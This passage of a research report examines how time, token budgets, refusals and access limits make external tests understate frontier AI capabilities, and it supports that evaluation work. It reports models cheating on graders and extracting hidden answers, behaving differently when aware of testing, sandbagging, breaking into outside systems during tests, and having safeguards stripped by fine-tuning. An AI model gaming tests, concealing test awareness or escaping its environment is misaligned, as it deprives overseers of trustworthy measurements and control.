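These errors partly cancel across tasks, so an average over 71 tasks is much more precise than a result for one. But the hardest tasks matter most for safety, and there are usually few of them. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more when it estimated how long a cyber task the latest models could handle. After running DeepSeek-R1-0528 more than a thousand times, METR estimated that the model could complete half of the tasks that take a human 31 minutes, with an interval from 13 to 64 minutes. More attempts at the same tasks would probably narrow that interval only a little,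 because much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks METR happened to have. Writing new tasks takes longer than running old ones, and a short window rarely allows it.

### How much scores rise with more tokens

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, studied how much of a model's ability a limited token budget hides. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same simple scaffold and five sets of tasks. Each model made ten attempts at every task, each with a budget between 5 and 30 million tokens. When an attempt grew too long for the model's context window, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could also revise and resubmit its answer within an attempt, but it received feedback on whether each answer was correct in only half of the attempts.

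The researchers then compared the score at the largest budget with the score at the budget that other testers typically use.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many disciplines | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
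| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench | Clinical reasoning | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The average gains in mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam are rough, because gains varied widely between models and the mathematics set contained only 12 tasks. Gains in software engineering were small partly because typical budgets there are already large. When AISI compared budgets of 1 million and 10 million tokens, results on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25%. A rate limit that holds a tester to 1 million tokens can therefore lower its measured result, even if the curve is flat at 16 million.

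Small token budgets have lowered measured results most on cyber tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. In AISI's earlier work with Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. If that pattern holds, a tester who cuts the budget from 50 million tokens to 2 million loses the gains from between four and five doublings.

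A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. Across cyber and software tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With the 8 million that METR used for DeepSeek-R1, none of them would have completed it, including those that can carry out the attack from start to finish with more tokens.

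This affects the summary numbers that reach policymakers. AISI estimates the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time, and its estimate rises from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. The higher figure is uncertain because it extrapolates beyond the longest task in the set, which took 12 hours when AISI described the set in May 2026. But extrapolation alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

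Newer models also make better use of large token budgets than older ones. Until late 2025, according to AISI, many models stopped making progress early, so extra tokens mostly increased the cost. Testers who set a budget for those models and keep it so that results stay comparable will probably underestimate newer models by more each year. AISI calculated that, for models released over the previous year, its trend in cyber capability is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

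The measured gain may partly overstate how much extra tokens help an attacker. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model with a success if any of its submissions was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right, but only 9.3 points when it wasn't. Someone breaking into a network gets this kind of feedback because the exploit either works or fails, but someone following a model's advice on growing a pathogen may not find out for weeks. Success rates on most benchmarks fell when the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback.

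On some tests, a larger token budget seems to add almost nothing. All six models stopped improving on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens, and METR expected five of its six DeepSeek and Qwen models to gain little from more tokens. The strongest models can also do very well on a small budget. With only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks every time, so extra tokens could not have raised its score on them.

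None of these benchmarks covers biological weapons, so it is difficult to say what the results imply for tests of biological risk. Of the two question-and-answer benchmarks, a larger token budget raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam but not on HealthBench. A token limit could therefore barely change the score on a set of biology questions or lower it considerably, and the tester would have to check.

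Fortunately, the check is cheap. METR took its finished runs and calculated what the score would have been at every smaller budget, counting any run that had not yet finished as a failure. This needs no new queries. If the curve is flat well before the limit, the budget was probably large enough for that scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues put a number on the slope at the end of the curve:

growth at the limit = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

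They call the remaining growth weak if it is below one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model scores 40% at 4 million tokens and 43% at 8 million. The formula gives about 10 points per tenfold increase, far above the threshold, so the tester should present 43% as a lower bound. Even a tester with only a week and a strict rate limit can make this calculation and report the result this way. A flat curve is less conclusive, because the scaffold may have stopped helping the model while a better one would let it keep improving.

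### How much scores rise with more labour

The evidence on skilled labour is older, and few researchers have varied the hours while keeping everything else the same. The best-known cases are low scores that another team later overturned, and Petrov and Volkov recount two. Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from 2024, originally gave success rates of 5% on one type of memory error and 24% on another. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, raised these to 100% and 76% with what Petrov and Volkov call straightforward changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of beginner-level hacking tasks, the published success rate for GPT-4o was up to 40%. A team including Petrov and Volkov reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of elicitation.

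Five weeks is longer than any testing window METR is known to have had for an OpenAI model. But the gap between 40% and 92% doesn't measure how much a one-week tester would miss, because these are striking cases chosen to show that under-elicitation happens, and some of the original tests gave the model very little help. Nobody has published the weekly scores either, and most of the gain may have come in the first week.

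Palisade's own contest suggests that the early hours of elicitation can matter most. In March 2025 it invited teams to enter AI agents in a 48-hour event with 20 challenges, alongside about 400 human teams. The organisers had used one of their existing agents to set the difficulty and expected AI to solve about half of the challenges. Four of the seven agents solved 19. One of the four teams had spent about 500 hours developing its scaffold, and another had spent 17. A third agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available programming tool, which Palisade's staff had only prompted to solve such challenges.

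The organisers' forecast was therefore much too low, and somebody else showed this with very little effort. Nearly 500 additional hours brought no visible gain, but four agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, so the test could not show much difference between them. A week later, at Cyber Apocalypse, the team that had spent 500 hours on its scaffold solved 20 of 62 challenges and Claude Code solved 5. These challenges were more varied, and many required a connection to external machines, which Palisade's set-up lacked. Teams also built their agents independently, without a common model, so neither event isolates the effect of labour. Plausibly, a general scaffold does well on tasks that suit it, and the extra hours help when the tasks change.

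METR's experience also suggests that scaffolds do not always need long development. It usually relies on fairly simple ones. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and takes the next action. Triframe, which is somewhat more elaborate, adds an adviser before each step. METR (2026) compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the specialised programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Neither seemed to do better than the defaults when METR measured how long a task Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete. If the developers' own products add nothing on these tasks, an external tester with a well-tried scaffold may lose little in a short window. This may not hold for cyber tests, where AISI says its own simple scaffold understates what models can do.

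A longer testing window would not necessarily bring more labour. METR spent roughly one working day on elicitation for each of the six DeepSeek and Qwen models it tested. The models were already public and METR used them through a commercial service, so no developer had set a testing window or a date for the findings. METR spent less time on them than on some previous models, and it acknowledges that other scaffolds might bring out much more of their ability. It presumably had better uses for its staff, since even the best of the six was only about as capable as the leading models from late 2024. A small organisation constantly has to ration staff time in this way, so a developer that gave it twenty days instead of five might get only a few extra days of skilled work.

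### Faults and changes during a test

In its June 2025 tests, METR wanted to run Qwen2.5-72B with a larger token budget but had difficulty because the API through which it sent requests was unreliable. As a result, Qwen2.5-72B was the only one of the six models for which METR could not say that more tokens would make little difference.

Unreliable connections lower scores most when attempts are long. Suppose that each request has a 0.1% chance of failing, and that a failed request ends the attempt. An attempt with 20 requests then has a 98% chance of avoiding a failure, but one with 1,000 requests, the length that Irregular allowed in its cyber tests, has only a 37% chance. If the tester counts broken attempts as failures, even a perfect model would score 37% on the 1,000-request attempts. A scaffold that resends failed requests mostly solves the problem, but somebody has to notice the fault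 and write the code to resend them.

Slow responses cause similar problems. McFadyen and colleagues stopped any request that took longer than 90 minutes, then repeated every interrupted attempt so that none remained in their data. A tester with a few days and a strict rate limit may be unable to do this. Leaving out the interrupted attempts would distort the score in a different way, because they are likely to be the ones in which the model was thinking longest about the hardest tasks.

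The model can also change. AISI's first results for Mythos Preview were out of date once it received the newer checkpoint, which completed both simulated attacks. When a new version arrives mid-test, the tester can finish the work on the old version, start again on the new one, or divide its attempts between them. In the illustrative test with 2 million tokens per attempt, starting again takes another 6.9 days. Dividing ten attempts leaves five for each version, and even ten were too few to tell the two Mythos checkpoints apart. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of outside assessments that rely on non-public information. A developer that sends a better checkpoint on the fourth day of a one-week test may mean to help, but the tester then has three days to repeat what it can.

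## What stays hidden without a helpful-only model or fine-tuning?

Even with plenty of time and a high rate limit, an external tester can record a low score because the model refused the task. Most tests of dangerous capabilities give points for correct answers or finished tasks and none for refusals. Unless someone separates refusals from failed attempts, a model that can break into a network but refuses to scores the same as one that can't.

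### How refusals lower a score

Suppose a model could correctly answer 60 of 100 questions about dangerous viruses, but refuses 50 of the 100. If the refusals fall evenly across easy and hard questions, it gets 30 right and the tester reports 30%. The tester could instead leave out the refused questions, which gives 30 out of 50, or 60%. But refusals probably don't fall evenly, because developers train models to refuse the most dangerous requests, which are the ones the tester most needs answered. The score on the remaining questions may therefore be a poor guide to how well the model could answer the refused ones.

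Refusals affect long tasks more, because one refusal, like one failed request, can end the whole attempt. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5% chance of triggering a refusal or filter that ended the attempt, a model capable of every step would finish only 19% of its attempts.

Some refusals are also hard to spot. A model may give a vague answer instead of openly declining, which an automatic grader will mark wrong. The refusal may also come from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before the user's text. Charnock and colleagues note that testers who can read this prompt can better tell whether a model lacked the ability to answer or was following an instruction not to.

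### What each form of access restores

Using a helpful-only model removes most refusals but leaves any safety classifier in place, so a tester also needs a way to switch the classifiers off. If only the classifiers are off, the model itself can still refuse. Google's external testers seem to have had this problem with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, because the deepest access the Future of Life Institute lists for them is the ordinary model with its filters disabled.

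Even a helpful-only model may perform below its ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training against open refusals alone could produce a model that attempts the task but does it badly without saying so. The tester would see an ordinary wrong answer and have little reason to suspect that the model was capable of more.

Reading a model's chain of thought, the working text that many recent models write before they answer, helps with this problem. It can show why a score is low, although it does not raise the score. For example, a model might work out the right answer to a chemistry question and then decide to withhold it, or it might make a mistake halfway through. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, several outside organisations received direct access to the chain of thought, which let them identify sandbagging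 or scheming that might not be visible anywhere else.

### Why fine-tuning can bring out more than prompting

A tester who relies on prompts has to find words that make the model use a skill. With fine-tuning, the tester supplies examples of good answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make similar answers more likely. If the model already has the skill, a few examples may be enough, because training only has to change when the model uses it. Teaching a new skill usually takes many more examples.

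When a model's score rises after fine-tuning, testers can't easily tell whether it already had the skill or just learned it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately hiding models' skills. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. One coding model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) wrote good programs with the password, but without it copied the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password, and could compare each result with the model's score when the password was used.

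Training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that required a long answer, such as a program or a mathematical solution. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a long one. Training on one subject often recovered performance in others too, even where the researchers had hidden each subject behind a different password.

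The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model recovered only part of its skill, however many it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, because those tests used examples from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for producing correct answers. This recovered most of the coding skill but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model gave too few correct answers to reward.

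Hofstätter and colleagues used the same method in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), and Taylor and colleagues turned it into a contest with a time limit, which resembles a short external testing window. One team built five models from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and trained two of them to secretly underperform on some tests. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to find the two underperforming models.

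The second team began with 160 person-hours, or a little over a week of full-time work for each member. It could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' activations, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, missed one that was underperforming and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, it still classified only two of the five correctly, because training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too.

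But training on a single correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of both underperforming models. Restoring performance is more useful for a release decision than correctly detecting deliberate underperformance, because the model's highest score matters whether or not the underperformance was deliberate.

Two weaker forms of training failed to restore the hidden performance: training on examples from other tasks and training the model to stop refusing. The second failure suggests that a skill can stay hidden even after a model stops refusing, which is a reason for caution about helpful-only models.

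### Fine-tuning compared with prompt attacks

Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which is called unlearning. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested how well this works. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to produce 65 versions meant to lack knowledge of dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and military uses). They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which changes the model's weights or activations. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective form of tampering.

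The table gives scores on multiple-choice biology questions for the original model and for the best version from four of the methods.

| Model | Score before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
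| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the representation rerouting model knew almost no relevant biology, since its score of 28% is close to chance. Tampering raised the score to within four points of the original model's. A helpful-only version would probably not have exposed this knowledge either, because the model was not refusing the questions. Tamper attack resistance was the only method in the table that withstood tampering fairly well, but it left the model barely fluent and so unfit to sell.

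Some of the fine-tuning used biology papers, so it might have taught the models biology they didn't already know. The first row of the table is some evidence against this. If a short round of training could teach much biology, the original model should have improved too, but tampering raised its score by only one point. Tampering seems to recover knowledge that earlier training suppressed, and to add little to a model whose knowledge wasn't suppressed.

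The fine-tuning also took little computation. It ran for at most 16 training steps, and Che and colleagues found that tampering needed less computation than the leading prompt attacks. An external tester with one week could therefore gain a lot from fine-tuning access if the developer's system was ready and the tester had suitable examples.

### How far the results carry over to frontier models

These experiments used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. None measured how much fine-tuning raises a frontier model's score, so the size of the gains there may be quite different.

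A little fine-tuning can probably remove refusals from closed models too. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, note that AI companies let customers fine-tune their frontier models and that attackers can use this access to bypass the safeguards. Che and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on about ten examples did so for GPT-3.5, a closed model.

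Fine-tuning is less certain to reveal a skill that a frontier model hides for its own reasons. A password is a simple rule, and a real model might use a much more complicated one to decide when to underperform. Greenblatt and colleagues had also recently trained their models to do the hidden task well, which may have made the skill unusually easy to recover. They partly checked this with tiny models that learned the password rule from the start of training. Fine-tuning recovered the skill in these models too, but it took two to four times as many examples.

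The experiments are a poor guide to long tasks. An expert can write a good answer to a biology question fairly quickly, but a good example of a network attack that takes a human 20 hours is much harder to produce. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples, which is becoming a practical concern in coding and mathematics. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, but it requires many graded attempts, and a rate limit could make it impossible to run enough of them within a testing window. Fine-tuning also doesn't show what the model could do with better tools or a better scaffold.

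### What external testers have received

In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch reported that Google DeepMind had given outside groups, apparently including the UK institute, pre-release access to Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models still had their safety training, Gemini 1.0 Ultra also had its filters on, and the testers could not fine-tune either model.

Access had improved by 2025. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that at least one tester of GPT-5 had unfiltered access to a helpful-only model or a base model (one with little training beyond predicting text). xAI and Z.ai reported similar access for Grok 4 and GLM-4.6. These answers describe the deepest access any tester received, so other testers of the same models may have had less.

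In 2026 OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, its raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual safeguards. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the UK institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

Later that year, some outsiders started working inside the companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It had data on training and computation and results from unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's list of what the four organisations may receive, including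 checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

| Model or programme | External tester | Reported access | Fine-tuning by the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Unnamed groups | Safety training and filters on | Not allowed |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2024 | Unnamed groups | Safety training on | Not allowed |
| GPT-5, 2025 | At least one of several | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not listed |
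| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Unnamed groups | Filters off | Not listed |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Unnamed groups | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | "Railfree" version, raw chain of thought | Not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Cyber classifiers off | Not reported |
| Work inside Anthropic, August to October 2026 | METR | Training data, results from unreleased models, interviews | Not reported |
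| Work inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire | Checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems | Not named |

None of these accounts describes an external tester fine-tuning a closed frontier model since the start of 2025. It may still have happened, because companies publish few details and government testers may have private arrangements. Charnock and colleagues say companies have offered fine-tuning on custom data before, citing an OpenAI document from 2023. OpenAI has since fine-tuned its own open-weight models to estimate the worst case, but this was not external testing.

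People in the field expected fine-tuning to become standard. In the comments on Adler's *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), someone who worked on early plans for such safety tests in 2022 recalled arguing that the tests would be "worse than useless" without fine-tuning. Colleagues agreed, and said they would start with weaker methods and add fine-tuning later. Nearly three years on, the commenter was surprised and sad that fine-tuning still wasn't the norm.

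In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external tester had tried white-box access on a closed model. Work inside companies may change that. OpenAI has promised Apollo Research the tools and computation for independent testing, which could include fine-tuning. Researchers from Goodfire, which specialises in studying what happens inside models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

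### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that extensive access does not guarantee a usable measurement. OpenAI gave METR the two versions of the model, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and answers to a risk questionnaire. Refusals and invisible reasoning, the two restrictions that most often hide a model's ability, were largely gone.

METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or breaking the rules of the task. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden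 source code that contained the expected answer.

METR then had to decide what to do with these attempts, and the estimate depended almost entirely on that decision.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

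If a tester counts a cheating attempt as a failure, they still don't know whether the model could have done the task properly, which is also the problem with counting a refusal as a failure. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding the loophole may have taken skill. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and the resulting interval runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

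The estimate is so sensitive because METR had few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more. A strong model completes nearly all the short tasks, so the few long ones largely determine where its success rate falls to 50%. The shortage had already affected tests of other models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks.

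Fine-tuning might have helped METR train the model to follow the rules, but it would not have given METR more long tasks. METR thinks the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats. A tester with enough time could therefore rewrite the tasks, close their loopholes and run them again.

METR still reached a conclusion about risk, judging that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research and would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. The judgement may well be right, but part of the evidence came from the company being tested.

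METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR says the review dealt with confidential information and did not change the report's conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

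METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved and by OpenAI's willingness to report it, since more serious problems would probably have come to light as well. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test much less often than GPT-5.5 did. The newer model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing this down, and testers cannot tell which even with access to its chain of thought.

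### Apollo's case for white-box access

In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research argues that external testers need to look inside models. It asks that they get at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's activations. If a company can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants external testers to be able to do the same.

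Part of its evidence comes from a joint project with OpenAI on o3. When the researchers removed passages from the model's chain of thought in which it speculated about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages instead, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester with only black-box access can't edit a model's reasoning like this.

Apollo also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, but its activations suggested awareness in 6.5% of cases. If those readings are accurate, someone who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of these cases.

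This is good evidence that models can behave differently when they think they are being tested, but weaker evidence that outsiders with access to activations would reach the right conclusions. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, a method that looked for signs of deception in the activations correctly identified one underperforming model, but it also wrongly flagged honest ones, and the team found the results hard to trust. Fine-tuning worked better in the contest. Apollo asks for both activation access and fine-tuning, and it would benefit from getting them because testing models is its business.

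Apollo's main concern is also deception, rather than a model's ability to design a virus or attack a network. A helpful-only model with its filters off may reveal most of what matters about those abilities, unless the model is underperforming on purpose or the developer has tried to remove the relevant knowledge.

### Do such tests overstate the risk?

A common objection is that ordinary users of a closed model never get a helpful-only version and can't freely fine-tune the model. If a dangerous skill appears only after a tester removes every safeguard, the test may overstate what the public can do with the product.

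The objection is partly right. When a company sells access to a model on its own servers, with good filters and no fine-tuning service, testing the product as sold gives the most direct evidence of what an unskilled user will get. But users find jailbreaks, as the UK institute repeatedly did with GPT-5.6, and a user with a good one has something close to a helpful-only model. A jailbreak is less convenient, because the company may notice and ban the account, but it can expose the same skills.

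Fine-tuning can also help predict what future jailbreaks will reveal. Che and colleagues found that the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of their 65 models. They then tried a private prompt attack from the UK institute, which most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. If larger models behave the same way, a tester who fine-tunes a model and still finds nothing has fairly good evidence, though not a guarantee, that prompts won't find much either.

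Some companies sell fine-tuning, and Charnock and colleagues cite GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through Microsoft's Azure service. The company can inspect the training data first, but Egler and colleagues point out that an attacker may get past the safeguards with examples that look harmless. They built an automated auditor that examines the data and compares the model before and after training. A realistic test would give external testers the same service, with its checks in place, and see what they can get past those checks. UK AISI lists a new fine-tuning service among the changes that could justify testing a model again.

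Stolen weights are a clearer case, because a thief can remove the refusals and fine-tune the model. AI Lab Watch argues that testers need deep access to assess this threat. The thief would still need the hardware to run a very large model and people who know how to train one, so the threat comes more from states and well-funded groups than from lone amateurs.

The objection also leaves out the developer's own staff, who use models before release and may have versions the public never gets. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cyber test. Claude models also got out of test environments that Anthropic had meant to seal off and entered other organisations' real systems. Neither case involved a malicious customer, so limits on what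 customers can do would not have helped.

Testers can largely answer the objection by reporting two scores, one for the product as sold and one without its safeguards. Suppose a model completes 5% of a set of hacking tasks with its safeguards on and 70% with them off. The 5% measures what most customers will get, and the 65-point gap shows how much the company is relying on its safeguards. A tester who receives only the guarded version can report the 5%, but cannot tell this model from one that would score 5% even without safeguards.

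## How much more effort do developers apply in their own tests?

Developers can remove a model's safeguards whenever they like, and only their own launch plans limit how long they test it. Their tests therefore usually get more elicitation effort than external ones. It is hard to say how much more, because companies publish scores and methods far more readily than the staff hours or compute they spent on testing.

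### Internal and external tests compared

OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra allow the closest comparison, because each covers internal and external tests of the same model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical, its highest risk level, for cybersecurity.

Anthropic reports that it used a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 to test whether the model could run an influence campaign on its own. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage on how the company checked its dangerous-capability tests for refusals and sandbagging. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from tests of two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot. Another Claude model then graded each transcript for signs of these problems, such as deliberate inaccuracy.

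The last column of the table lists what OpenAI's capability assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra leave out.

| Input | Developers' own tests | External tests | Left out by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Single runs of 12 to 29 hours with Astra and several days with GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly three working days to three weeks in total | Total length of internal testing |
| Checkpoints during training | Interim versions of Astra; two partly trained snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 | Two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol for SecureBio | How many versions staff tested, and when |
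| Helpful-only version | Astra (biology), Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra for SecureBio | Whether the internal cyber tests used one |
| Fine-tuning for dangerous tasks | OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss | No reported case on a closed frontier model since the start of 2025 | Whether staff tried it on GPT-5.6 or Astra |
| Computation | Up to 64 subagents working in parallel with Astra | No figures | Total for capability tests |
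| Staff | In-house security and biology experts | Specialists at SecureBio, Irregular, METR and the UK institute | Headcount and hours on either side |
| Knowledge of the training data | Direct access | Usually none | Which test questions the model had seen |

Developers can also keep testing after they reach a first answer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first judged that Astra might reach the Critical level, then ran further evaluations and concluded that it did. An external tester whose testing window closes after the first judgment can report only that the model might reach that level.

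Knowing the training data mainly helps testers make a score more accurate rather than higher. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. But in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different flaw from 2024 that it recalled. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about many of these flaws in training, so it built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had known about. An outsider who knows the cutoff date could build a similar set, given enough time. The UK institute, which tested Astra on competition mathematics, could only warn that its estimate might be too high because the model may have seen the problems in training.

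External testers cannot copy some of the tests developers run internally. One of OpenAI's tests of whether its models can speed up AI research uses 41 real bugs from its own experiments, which had taken its researchers hours or days to fix. In another, the model has to write fast code for OpenAI's own hardware. METR has to approximate such work with tasks it can write and share.

Using a helpful-only version of Astra made little difference in OpenAI's hardest biology tests. In one, on the effects of mutations on a human protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40. In another, on how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of other mammals, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42. Refusals mattered much more in an easier multiple-choice test of laboratory know-how. Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer, and the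 second figure is above OpenAI's 80% threshold for concern.

### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed account of how OpenAI estimated what a determined attacker could do with them. The company fine-tuned a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

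The researchers had in mind a group of attackers with machine-learning experts, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used the same reinforcement-learning system OpenAI uses to train its commercial models, so their training methods were probably better than those of nearly anyone outside a leading AI company.

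OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser while answering expert questions. Early experiments showed it was worst at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another model, o3, plant errors in real protocols. They then trained gpt-oss to spot those errors. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges with a command line and a browser. They blocked websites that contained the solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

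The main baseline was o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, the level under Critical. The biology tests compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a helpful-only version of o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. It generally beat the other open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version exceeded the expert score of about 20%.

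The cyber training raised scores on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and left them below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The researchers also tried training on successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several next steps, but no method added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code in private might accept that number, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

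OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

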